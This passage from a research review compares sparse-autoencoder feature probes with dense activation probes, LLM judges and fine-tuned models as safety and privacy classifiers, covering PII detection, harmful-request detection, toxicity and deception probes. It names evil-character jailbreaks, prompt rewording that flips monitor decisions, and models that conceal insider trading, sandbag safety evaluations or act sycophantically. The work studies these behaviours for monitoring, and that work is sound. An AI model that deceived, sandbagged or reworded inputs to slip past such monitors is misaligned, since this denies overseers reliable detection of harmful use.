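The alternative is also less cumbersome than Goodfire suggests. Minko and colleagues built a family of models with 145 to 209 million parameters that screen for unsafe content and find PII in a single pass. Users can specify the labels in words when they run the model, so a new task doesn't always require another one. However, training used 467,273 examples, and the models' accuracy on PII is modest. On a Russian benchmark with strict matching, the best F1 among them after post-processing was 75.7% for names and 68.7% for addresses. The language, data and scoring differ from Rakuten's, so these figures don't show which approach is more accurate, but they do suggest that using one small model for many tasks can reduce accuracy on some of them.

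Goodfire also argues that probes need very little training data. The closest test of the alternative, fine-tuning a model, comes from OpenAI (2026), which released a fine-tuned PII detector called Privacy Filter in April 2026, six months after Goodfire's report. Like Rakuten's detector, Privacy Filter labels tokens. It has 1.5 billion parameters, of which only 50 million are active at a time. OpenAI tried it on a set of legal and medical questions whose labelling rules differed from its own because they counted only information about the person asking as PII.

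| Share of the new training data | F1 (tokens) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.545 |
| 1% | 0.879 |
| 10% | 0.962 |
| 50% | 0.983 |

A detector already trained on the general task can thus adapt with little data. This weakens Goodfire's argument for PII but perhaps not for other targets, since a classifier for prompt injection, for example, couldn't build on what Privacy Filter learned about names and addresses. OpenAI also confirms part of Goodfire's case, since users can't change what Privacy Filter counts as PII without fine-tuning it again. Goodfire raised the risk that such adaptation makes a detector worse at its original task, and OpenAI doesn't report how well the adapted version does on the original benchmark.

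Rakuten also could not easily have used Privacy Filter without adapting it. Its recall on synthetic Japanese text was 0.866. In another synthetic test, which placed a clue such as "my phone number is" before the PII, its recall was 0.956 in English and 0.758 in Japanese. The text and scoring differ too much from Goodfire's to rank the two detectors, but the results support Goodfire's decision to train both the SAE and the detector on Japanese text. Fine-tuned detectors are also in practical use, since OpenAI runs an adapted version of Privacy Filter in its own privacy workflows.

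Goodfire's remaining argument, which is specific to SAEs, is that readable features should help developers check whether a probe has learned something meaningful or only an accident of the training data, as with the formatting requests in Anthropic's experiment. But Rakuten's choice of a random forest improved accuracy while making the classifier harder to read than a logistic regression with a few weights. A random forest may use thousands of features across many trees, and the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others.

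Given that Rakuten is running a sidecar, the results on real messages justify using SAE features rather than raw activations. The reason to run a sidecar instead of a fine-tuned model is that it could support more detectors. If Rakuten only ever wants to find these four types of PII, the fine-tuned DeBERTa looks like the better choice, because it is smaller and misses fewer items. Goodfire doesn't report whether Rakuten has added other probes to the sidecar.

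### Accuracy and cost against LLM judges

Many companies would handle this task with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to find the PII and state its answer in words. Goodfire tested the sidecar model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a judge and got an F1 of 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe on the same model.

Goodfire takes this as evidence that a model's activations can contain a lot of information that prompting doesn't elicit. That seems right, but access to activations wasn't the probe's only advantage. It had also trained on labelled examples of the task, while the judge had only its instructions. The judge also had to write out its findings, and a small model can easily make mistakes in that format. A fairer test of the value of activations would fine-tune Llama on the same examples and let it answer in words. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning can work for this task, and the DeBERTa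 result shows that a trained model can do well without a probe.

The 96% also says less about missed items than it might seem to. With perfect precision, an F1 of 0.96 requires a recall of only

$$R = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1} = \frac{0.96}{1.04} \approx 0.92$$

The detector could therefore have missed almost 8% of the items, or none, and still have produced this figure. Goodfire reports it without naming the test set, so the figure should not be taken as the detector's accuracy on live messages.

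Larger judges did about as well as the probe, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. (Goodfire's customer story gives the range as 15 to 500 times.) Both judges are models from 2025, and the ratios depend on that year's prices.

These savings come from probing and have little to do with SAEs. A judge must process its instructions along with the message, then generate an answer token by token, and it usually has to be a large model to do the job well. A probe needs only one pass through a small model, followed by a small calculation. Goodfire notes that the savings apply equally to activation probes, and shows the SAE probe in the cost comparison only because it was the most accurate.

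If anything, the SAE slightly increases the computing resources the probe needs. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, point out that SAE encoders use GPU memory and add computation, which matters most when a system reads features from several layers. Rakuten's SAE adds little to what the sidecar already uses, because it reads only one layer and its encoder has about 134 million weights (4,096 × 32,768), less than 2% of the sidecar's eight billion parameters.

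The sidecar is a bigger expense, and it explains why other probes have saved far more. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes for Gemini, which read raw activations, performed better than language models at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The two ratios are hard to compare because the judges differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Gemini's activations were already available, while Rakuten has to pay for every pass through Llama. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports massive savings from probes over language-model monitors, but explicitly assumes that the monitored model's activations cost nothing.

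A probe itself adds practically no latency, as Bissell said in the podcast. But if Rakuten wants to remove PII before sending a message to an outside provider, it has to wait for the sidecar to process the message.

In its text, Goodfire doesn't compare the sidecar's running cost with that of the fine-tuned DeBERTa, and it describes the DeBERTa's size only as considerably smaller than the sidecar's. A DeBERTa-based prompt-injection detector in Minko and colleagues' comparison has 184 million parameters, about 2% as many as Llama 3.1 8B. Even if the sidecar stopped after layer 12 of its 32 layers, it would use more than ten times as many parameters as a model of that size. For a single task, the fine-tuned model is therefore probably also cheaper to run.

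### Evidence from live use

Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, said on the Latent Space podcast that the detector runs on all of Rakuten's user queries every day. That makes it a fully deployed system, unlike Anthropic's experiment. Neither Goodfire nor Rakuten has published its error rate on those queries. In its customer story, Goodfire promises "best-in-class recall" but gives no rate, and the phrase seems at odds with the research report, in which DeBERTa had the higher partial-match recall.

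False alarms on live traffic are also undocumented. They do less harm than missed PII, but they can make a request impossible to fulfil, as when a customer asks an agent to find a hotel near a certain street and the detector deletes the street name. Shinichi Saito of Rakuten raised a similar problem in October 2025, at a meeting of an AI security committee of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The minutes, *AI セキュリティ分科会（第 3 回）議事要旨* (2025), record his example of a travel booking that the guardrail must let through even though its place name contains a forbidden keyword.

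That meeting took place eleven days before Goodfire published its report. Rakuten's own public documents add little about the detector. The slides for the meeting, *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について* (Saito and Hirate, 2025), present guardrails that mask names, email addresses and phone numbers. They demonstrate these on an assistant for mobile-phone customers, which is a different service, and mention neither Goodfire nor SAEs. When asked about the technology, Saito replied that Rakuten itself had built the guardrails in the presentation and that its services can combine several tools, including other companies' products. His answer is compatible with Goodfire's account but doesn't confirm it. Earlier that year, Rakuten's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) had stated that the company develops and applies guardrails to remove personal data from its models' inputs and outputs,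 also without naming a method.

The public evidence for Rakuten's SAE detector comes from a report that Rakuten and Goodfire wrote together and from Goodfire's own statements. There is little reason to doubt that Rakuten deployed the detector, but nobody outside the two companies has replicated the accuracy results, and the real messages are private. *Speculative Probing* (2026) reports the nearest outside test, which placed PII in half of a set of long documents and trained probes, without an SAE, to tell which documents contained it. A probe that first pooled the whole document into one vector was right 72% of the time, while two probes that took account of position were right on all 100 test documents. This supports looking for PII token by token and shows that SAE features are not necessary for finding it. But all the PII in training and testing was synthetic, so the experiment does not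 show whether probes on raw activations would have stayed accurate on messages like Rakuten's.

Goodfire also wrote that the features behind the probe's decisions were very interpretable in its initial investigations. It left those results for future work and has not published them, so outsiders cannot tell which features the detector uses to label a word as someone's name.

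## Controlled comparisons with probes on raw activations

Anthropic and Rakuten each tested a single task, on data that outsiders can't examine. Researchers at MIT, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere have since compared SAE probes with dense probes on many other tasks. Dense probes usually did as well or better. The main results favouring SAE probes come from two studies that gave the SAE probe the whole text but the dense probe only the last token.

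### Adding features to a toolkit

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They included some they expected to be hard for any probe.

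The activations came from layer 20 of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, and the features came from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. In the main experiments, all probes used only the last token. The team repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

The probes on raw activations used five methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on the top principal components, nearest neighbours, XGBoost, and a small neural network. The SAE probes used logistic regression on 16 or 128 features. In preliminary tests, the total number of features in the SAE mattered little, but probes did better when the SAE had more active features per token and when they used more features as inputs. Sparsity makes features easier to read, so there seems to be some trade-off between readability and accuracy.

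A simple count of wins would not show whether SAE probes are worth having. A method that loses on most datasets could still be useful if a developer can tell in advance where it will win. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated a developer with a toolkit of methods, a test they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded that method's AUC on separate test data. They did this once with the five dense methods alone and again with SAE probes added:

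$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{choice from dense and SAE probes}) - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{choice from dense probes})$$

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test AUC fell slightly when SAE probes were available.

Giving a developer SAE probes as an extra option can make the outcome worse because validation scores are noisy. Suppose that on some dataset a dense probe would score 0.90 on new data and an SAE probe 0.88. If the validation examples happen to favor the SAE probe, the developer picks it and loses 0.02. To be worth adding, SAE probes have to be better often enough to make up for such mistakes.

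Choosing by validation score also protects researchers from mistaking luck for a real advantage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, Kantamneni and Engels recall that SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when the team took the best test score for each method. Once the team chose methods by validation score, they could no longer reliably pick the winner, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably luck.

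### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

Kantamneni and colleagues hypothesized that features help most when the training data are scarce or flawed, and they tested this by making the data worse in four ways.

| Problem | What the team changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 1,024 training examples down to 2 | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | Positive examples from 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain |
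| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Distribution shift | Altered test examples for eight datasets | Often worse than logistic regression on raw activations |

The toolkit test works only if the validation data resembles the test data, which it doesn't when labels are flipped or test examples are shifted. For those two problems, the team compared logistic regression on raw activations directly with a single SAE probe.

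Real labelling errors tend to fall on particular kinds of example, so flipping labels at random imitates them only crudely. The study also includes a natural case from CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature was active on ungrammatical text, but its activity often did not match the labels. The team had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label on about 25% of them.

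On the mislabelled sentences, a classifier using only that feature beat a probe on 128 features, which beat logistic regression on raw activations. All three had about the same accuracy over the full set of sentences, so the single-feature classifier must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Relying on few features seems to have protected the classifier from bad labels but caused more mistakes on the other sentences.

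The imbalance test was also much milder than the conditions a misuse monitor would face, since even its rarest class made up 5% of the data. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes, on 1 to 10 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones. The main results average the five best probes, so they are weak evidence on whether SAE features help. Expanding the real spam examples 10- or 20-fold with emails written by a language model made the best probes worse on average, apparently because they began to fit the style of the generated emails, but SAE probes kept improving.

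The tests of distribution shift used translated text, cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and harder versions of the grammar and logic tasks. In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". The best feature for this task had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. A reader of the feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", would not have expected this.

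Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether SAE probes failed on shifted data because they relied on irrelevant features. They had a language model rank eight features by relevance for each of three tasks, then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it. The larger problem seems to be that even relevant features can be narrower than the concept they appear to represent.

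A reader of the post objected that the study used layer 20 for every task, though the model may represent some concepts with a few clean features only at other layers. A dense probe can make up for this by combining many weakly related directions, but a probe restricted to 128 features is much less able to, so it might do worse than the dense probe even with a perfect SAE. The reply was that using one layer probably favours dense probes somewhat but is unlikely to make a big difference.

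The objection matters more for judging whether SAEs find a model's real concepts than for choosing a classifier. A developer who wants the most accurate classifier has no reason to care whether the dense probe was more accurate because it combined weak evidence. But trying several layers for both methods would be fairer and might improve the features' results on some tasks.

Better SAEs could also change the result, but there was little sign of this by early 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

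### Harmful intent and deception

Smith and colleagues studied one safety task in more depth. They trained probes to detect whether a user of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B was asking for something harmful. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

The team made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to comply, to some harmful prompts. One type of jailbreak instructed the model to play an evil character. The team also embedded prompts in innocuous requests, such as asking how many words a dangerous-sounding text contained. A probe that only reacted to alarming words would misclassify these requests. The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocuous requests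 that had not appeared in training.

Smith and colleagues expected dense probes to do better on familiar data and SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar data, because SAE probes have few inputs and so less opportunity to learn spurious correlations. The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar data.

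Two aspects of the experiment limit what it can show. The dense probe scored 0.999, so the features could at best tie it. The team had also used SAE features to find formatting differences between HarmBench and Alpaca, and removed those differences before the final comparison. Without this cleanup, the dense probe would presumably have learned some of them and generalized less well.

Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would work poorly. The SAE may have missed some relevant concepts or learned them imperfectly. It may also represent spurious patterns as neatly as real ones, in which case making a probe sparse would not favor the real ones.

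*SynthSAEBench* (2026) separates some of these possibilities by using artificial activations built from known features, so a vaguely defined concept can't explain a low score. Dense probes trained to detect these features had a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. At least some of the gap between probes and SAEs is therefore due to the SAEs themselves, although the benchmark doesn't show how much of the gap on harmful intent has the same cause.

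In March 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced that it was giving lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs. Its own experiment alone would not have prompted this, but other groups had reported disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, tasks on which they beat simpler methods should be easier to find. It speculated that the field had overinvested in SAEs, but kept them as a tool for exploring data and debugging strange behaviour. The decision concerned the value of a whole research programme, so it is weaker evidence about any particular classifier than the experiments are.

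Results on deception are similar but less one-sided. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, trained several kinds of probe on Llama 3.3 70B in 2025 and tested them on cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. Logistic regression on raw activations was best at distinguishing deceptive responses from unrelated transcripts, which determines how many false alarms a monitor raises on ordinary traffic. The methods did about equally well at distinguishing deceptive responses from honest ones.

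SAE features were also less useful than raw activations for classifying sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a linear probe on SAE features from Gemma 2 models was less accurate than one on raw activations.

### Results in favour of features

Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion in April 2025. They trained an SAE with 512,000 features on the model behind ChatGPT-4o and fine-tuned the SAE on conversations, but not on data for the classification tasks. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Their SAE probe max-pooled the features over the whole text and used the 1,000 that differed most between the classes.

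The max-pooled SAE probe generally beat logistic regression on the last token's raw activations, except on sentiment, where it did worse when training data was scarce. Tillman and Mossing think the model had already gathered the sentiment at the last token, so the other tokens mostly added noise. An SAE probe that used only the last token did better on this task, which supports their explanation.

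These comparisons assume that the operator can use only the activations the model has already computed. If more computation is possible, Tillman and Mossing recommend "prompted probing". They add a question after the text, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", run the model on the result, and train a dense probe on the final token's activations. The question prompts the model to collect the relevant information at that token.

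Prompted probing needed the least training data of all the methods, and with plenty of data it did about as well as the SAE probe. It was also more robust to distribution shift. In four tests of transfer between English and other languages or between single messages and conversations, it always did at least as well as a plain dense probe with the same accuracy on familiar data. The SAE probe did worse than the plain dense probe in two of the four. Combining SAE features with prompting added little.

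Tillman and Mossing suggest that both methods help by gathering information scattered across the text into one vector. If so, much of the SAE probe's advantage could come from this gathering rather than from the features themselves. An attention probe also gathers information from the whole text, without an SAE or an extra question, but they didn't test one. They did try max pooling on raw activations, which made the dense probe worse.

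The study also did not systematically test a fine-tuned classifier. Tillman and Mossing mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods at detecting harassment and violence. Their case for SAE probes is therefore strongest for operators who don't want to train a separate model for each task.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, also found that classifiers built on features beat both probes on raw activations and classifiers based on word counts on most tasks. The researchers added up each feature's values over the text, then replaced the total with one or zero depending on whether it passed a threshold. Classifiers built on these features reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of more than 0.8. Some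 also detected toxic text in languages on which they had not trained.

Turning features into ones and zeros probably doesn't explain the result, because Kantamneni and colleagues tried it and found no significant benefit. The number of features may matter more, since Gallifant and colleagues used the whole SAE, while Kantamneni and colleagues kept at most 128 features.

*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) reports a large gap between single features and dense probes in a model that predicts protein structures. The best single feature for recognizing strands, a type of local structure, had an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.82 for a dense probe. A probe on all the features together came closer but still fell short, with about 97% of the dense probe's F1 in one part of the model and about 82% in another.

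### How pooling and the baseline change the result

Comparing a pooled SAE probe with a last-token dense probe changes two things at once. If $A$ is the accuracy of a probe, the difference between them splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{features, pooled}} - A_{\text{raw, last}} = \underbrace{A_{\text{features, pooled}} - A_{\text{features, last}}}_{\text{gain from using the whole text}} + \underbrace{A_{\text{features, last}} - A_{\text{raw, last}}}_{\text{gain from using features}}$$

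Accuracy can rise overall even if switching to features lowers it, as long as using the whole text raises it by more. Kantamneni and colleagues show how much this matters by changing the pooling and the baseline in turn on a random subset of their datasets.

| SAE probe | Dense probe | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
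| Max-pooled or last token, chosen by validation score | Attention-pooled or last token, chosen by validation score | 8.7% |

With max pooling, SAE probes won about nine times as often as before, using the same features. When the probes on raw activations used attention pooling, which Anthropic's experiment had not tried, more than half of those wins disappeared.

The percentages probably represent very few datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a sample of 60, but none of the three percentages equals a whole number of wins out of 60. They do match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If the sample was actually 46, features still won against the stronger baseline on four datasets, which is too few to say what those datasets have in common.

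Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, make a cleaner comparison by using the same pooling rule for features and raw activations. They averaged each over up to 64 tokens and trained probes on eight language models to classify film reviews, product reviews, news topics and emotions. The probe on raw activations beat a probe on 100 features in all eight models, by about 1 to 4 percentage points. Pooling had a much larger effect, as a probe on 20 features was 8 to 18 points more accurate with mean pooling than with the last token alone. Pooling features and raw activations differently could therefore easily hide a difference of a few points between them.

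Their main subject was a flaw in SAE training that might have explained why SAE features perform worse than probes on raw activations. Language models produce a few "massive activations", extremely large values that occur mostly on particular tokens, such as the first in a text. As a result, a single direction accounted for more than 90% of the variance in the activations of six of the eight models. An SAE can then score well on reconstruction by reproducing that direction while reconstructing the rest poorly. In one model, the SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left a third of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

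Delisle and Tan corrected this by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. The correction made the most important features far more consistent between training runs in the affected models, but it changed the average accuracy of a probe on 20 features by less than one percentage point in every model. Massive activations therefore probably don't explain why dense probes do better. Delisle and Tan used fairly small SAEs, with about 3,000 to 16,000 features, so larger ones might narrow the gap.

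### Which results conflict

In an October 2026 review of 138 SAE studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues used the disagreement between Gallifant and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues as one of their main examples. The reviewers note that Gallifant and colleagues compared their SAE classifiers with last-token baselines, while Kantamneni and colleagues added attention-pooled ones. They warn against treating this difference as the whole explanation. Both teams examined pooling but differed in their models, data, classifiers and ways of choosing features.

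The same pattern appears when the other comparisons are set side by side.

| Study | SAE probe | Main dense baseline | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Last token or max-pooled, up to 128 features | Five last-token methods, plus attention pooling in one test | Dense, on most datasets |
| Smith and colleagues | Max-pooled or one fixed token, up to 50 features | Linear probe | Dense, mainly on unfamiliar data |
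| Delisle and Tan | Mean-pooled, 100 features | Mean-pooled logistic regression | Dense, in all eight models |
| Tillman and Mossing | Max-pooled, 1,000 features | Last-token logistic regression | Features, except on sentiment |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Summed, all features | Last-token probe | Features, on most tasks |

Pooled features beat only the simplest dense probe, which was limited to the last token. This is consistent with the finding that dense probes beat pooled features when they can also use the whole text.

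The results differ somewhat even on that question. Max-pooled features beat last-token baselines on only about a fifth of the datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues tested, but they did so on three of the four tasks in Tillman and Mossing's OpenAI study. The OpenAI study used a much larger model, an SAE fine-tuned on conversations, and up to eight times as many features in each probe. Its raw-activation probes also used only logistic regression, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues could choose among five methods. Any of these differences could have helped the features, but we can't tell from the studies which ones did.

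Gallifant and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE features can work in a new language. Two other groups, Kantamneni and colleagues and Tillman and Mossing, compared SAE probes with dense probes in a new language and found that the SAE probes often do worse. These findings are compatible, because a classifier can transfer reasonably well even if a dense probe transfers better. But the comparisons with dense probes do conflict with Anthropic's experiment, in which features beat raw activations on translated and encoded prompts.

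Settling these disagreements would take an experiment that changes one thing at a time. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose keeping the training and test data the same, trying several SAEs with the same rule for choosing features, and giving dense probes the same labels and amount of tuning. For now, they advise starting with a well-tuned probe on the original activations when developers already know what they want to detect. They see a stronger case for an SAE when its features can serve many questions, or when it has a demonstrated advantage in cost or precision.

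## Feature classifiers on other tasks

Rakuten's detector, which it built with Goodfire, appears to be the only SAE-based classifier that any company has publicly described as running on real users' traffic, though others may exist unannounced. The other examples from 2025 and 2026 are experiments on toxic text, harmful requests, proteins and images. One comes with SAEs that anyone can download. Many of the scores are good, but few of the researchers trained a dense probe on the same data. The scores therefore show that features can work on other tasks, but they are much weaker evidence about whether features are worth the extra trouble.

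### Toxic text in 13 languages

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope, a collection of SAEs it trained on seven of its own language models, with a separate SAE for every layer. The team's report, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), describes an experiment that uses a handful of features as a toxicity classifier with no learned weights. Alibaba Cloud presents this as one possible use of the toolkit and mentions no live service that relies on it.

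For each of 13 languages, the team used 4,000 labelled texts to choose features and 1,000 others to test them. Half of each set was toxic. A feature counted as active on a text if its value was above zero on at least one token. The team ranked the features at each layer by how much more often they were active on toxic text than on clean text:

$$\Delta_f = \Pr(f \text{ active} \mid \text{toxic}) - \Pr(f \text{ active} \mid \text{clean})$$

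It kept the top 1, 2, 5 or 10 features. The rule flags a text if any of them is active anywhere in the text.

Suppose a feature is active on 88% of toxic texts and 6% of clean ones, so $\Delta_f$ is 0.82. A rule that uses only this feature has 88% recall and a 6% false-positive rate. On a half-toxic test set, its accuracy is $(1+\Delta_f)/2$ = 91%, and its F1 is also about 0.91. Ranking single features by $\Delta_f$ is therefore the same as ranking them by accuracy on such a set. The team stresses that it trains nothing once the SAE exists, but it still uses the labels as training would, because they determine which features go into the rule.

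In English, the best F1 was above 0.90 for both the 1.7-billion-parameter and the 8-billion-parameter model. The best layers were in the middle or later part of the model, and using more than a few features helped little. These F1 scores are the best across all layers on the test texts, so they are probably slightly too high. The inflation should be small because the layer with the largest $\Delta_f$, which the team could identify without the test texts, was usually the best or close to it.

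An F1 of 0.90 on data that is half toxic would not be enough for most live traffic. For example, a classifier with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would get that score, but if only 1% of messages were toxic, it would raise 11 false alarms for every correct one. The rule also makes false alarms hard to reduce, because adding a feature can only add flags. An operator could require a feature value well above zero, but would lose some recall.

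The experiment supports the idea that feature classifiers need few labels. With a tenth of the labelled texts, the classifier kept about 99% of its original performance, averaged over the 13 languages. But this result uses whichever layer scored best on the test texts, so the tenth doesn't include any labels a developer would need to choose the layer.

The team also applied features chosen on English text, unchanged, to the other languages. The features transferred well to Russian, French and several other European languages, less well to Arabic and Chinese, and worst to Amharic. They transferred better in the larger model. When the team chose features separately for each language, related languages shared more of their top ten features than distant ones did, especially in the middle layers. Combining the best feature from each of several layers helped most in the languages where a single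 layer did poorly.

Toxicity features seem to be partly shared between languages and partly language-specific. This fits the successful transfer in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, and suggests that Anthropic's good result on translated prompts may depend on the languages involved. A low F1 in a distant language would be weak evidence of transfer, because a rule that flags every text scores 0.67 on a test set where half the texts are toxic.

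The toxicity experiment doesn't include a dense probe. One might have scored higher in English, and its score might have dropped more or less than the features' did in Amharic. The experiment also lacks a comparison with single entries of the raw activations, which would have been easy to run through the same selection procedure.

*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) reports an experiment comparing single SAE features with single raw coordinates, the values the SAE takes as input. The researchers used 600 labelled texts to choose one feature and one coordinate for each class, then measured how well each alone ranked 1,200 other texts. The raw coordinates did better. The SAEs had only 1,024 features each, so a larger one might have contained a better match for some classes. Still, the result shows that a good score from a single feature is weak evidence for SAEs until someone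 has tested a single raw coordinate on the same task.

### Virulent proteins

In April 2026, participants in a 48-hour hackathon compared features with raw activations as ways to tell virulent proteins from benign ones. The activations came from RFDiffusion3, which designs proteins, and RoseTTAFold3, which predicts how proteins fold.

The participants trained SAEs at five places in the two models. They then trained logistic regressions on the features and on the raw activations, using 220 proteins for training and 55 for testing. Related proteins resemble one another, so a classifier can score well just by recognizing families from the training set. To prevent this, the participants repeated the test with each group of similar proteins placed entirely in either the training set or the test set.

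In this stricter test, the best probe used features and had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.763 for a probe on raw activations from the same layer. At most other layers, raw activations did better.

The win for features could easily be luck, like those that Kantamneni and colleagues saw on noisy datasets. The participants give an uncertainty of 0.10 for the best score, almost twice the gap between the two inputs. They also singled out that layer after seeing the results for all five, which favours whichever probe did well by chance on 55 proteins. The hackathon experiment shows that both inputs carry some information about virulence, but it gives little reason to prefer features.

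### Harmful requests in altered form

A safety classifier also has to recognize a harmful request when the user presents it differently. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on two open models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained SAE probes on 1,200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and used another 300 to set a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless prompts. They then kept the weights and threshold fixed.

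On 300 unaltered test prompts, the results were as follows.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.941 | 0.919 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 7.3% | 6.0% |

The probes ranked prompts well but missed between a quarter and a third of the harmful ones, even when the prompts were unaltered. They also flagged slightly more harmless prompts than intended, but a threshold can easily miss its target by that much with so few harmless examples.

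Mei and Ma then altered the test prompts without changing what was requested. They added surrounding text, changed how the request was presented, or made small edits to its wording or punctuation. The AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every kind of change, so an operator who looked only at AUROC would have seen almost no effect, but between 4.2% and 9.5% of the probes' decisions flipped.

The features changed far more than the decisions did. Mei and Ma measured this on 1,000 other prompts with 27 SAEs from eight models. When they changed the surrounding text or the presentation, 45% to 50% of the features active on the altered prompt had been inactive on the original. For small edits, the figure was 13% to 20%.

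The probe's formula explains how most decisions can survive this. If feature $f$ has weight $w_f$ and its value changes by $\delta_f$, the score changes by

$$\Delta s = \sum_f w_f\,\delta_f$$

Most features have no influence on this sum. The Gemma probe, for example, has nonzero weights for only 415 of the SAE's 65,536 features. Some changes in the other features raise the score and others lower it. A decision flips only if the total shift is larger than the distance between the original score and the threshold, so decisions are most likely to flip on prompts that originally scored close to the threshold.

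In a hypothetical example, a harmful prompt scores 1.5 on a probe with a threshold of 1.0. Presenting the prompt differently lowers one feature's contribution by 0.9 and raises another's by 0.3. The score falls to 0.9, so the probe misses the prompt. With the same change, a prompt that started at 2.5 would fall to 1.9, and the probe would still catch it.

Only a few features caused most of the errors. For each prompt, Mei and Ma picked out up to 20 features whose values shifted strongly and in the same direction across several alterations. They then tested alterations they hadn't used to choose the features. Restoring the features to their original values in the probe's input corrected about 72% of the probe's errors. This could help a developer find out why a probe fails, but it wouldn't help a live monitor, which receives the altered prompt without the original to compare it with.

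After Mei and Ma added 6,000 altered prompts to the training data, the probes still missed 18% to 24% of altered harmful prompts on average, depending on the model and how the researchers sampled the added prompts.

These probes read the features only at the last token of the original request, so a probe that pooled features across the whole text might behave differently. Mei and Ma also don't report results for a dense probe. Raw activations change too when new text is placed around a prompt, and we can't tell from this experiment whether a dense probe would have flipped more of its decisions or fewer.

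### SAEs trained with labels

An ordinary SAE may have no single feature for the concept a developer cares about. Anthropic addressed this by adding text on the topic to the SAE's training data. Some researchers go further and train the SAE with the classification labels.

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, reserve one feature for each labelled concept. Their guided SAE has the usual reconstruction loss plus a second term, which penalizes a reserved feature when its value disagrees with the label. With $n$ concepts, labels $y_i$ and reserved features $f_i$ between 0 and 1, that term is

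$$L_{\text{label}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \log f_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-f_i)\,\big]$$

An experiment on Llama 3 8B compared the guided SAE with an otherwise similar SAE that had no labels. The table gives the accuracy of the best single feature.

| Target | Unguided SAE | Guided SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Personal information (average of 24 types) | 0.71 | 0.91 |

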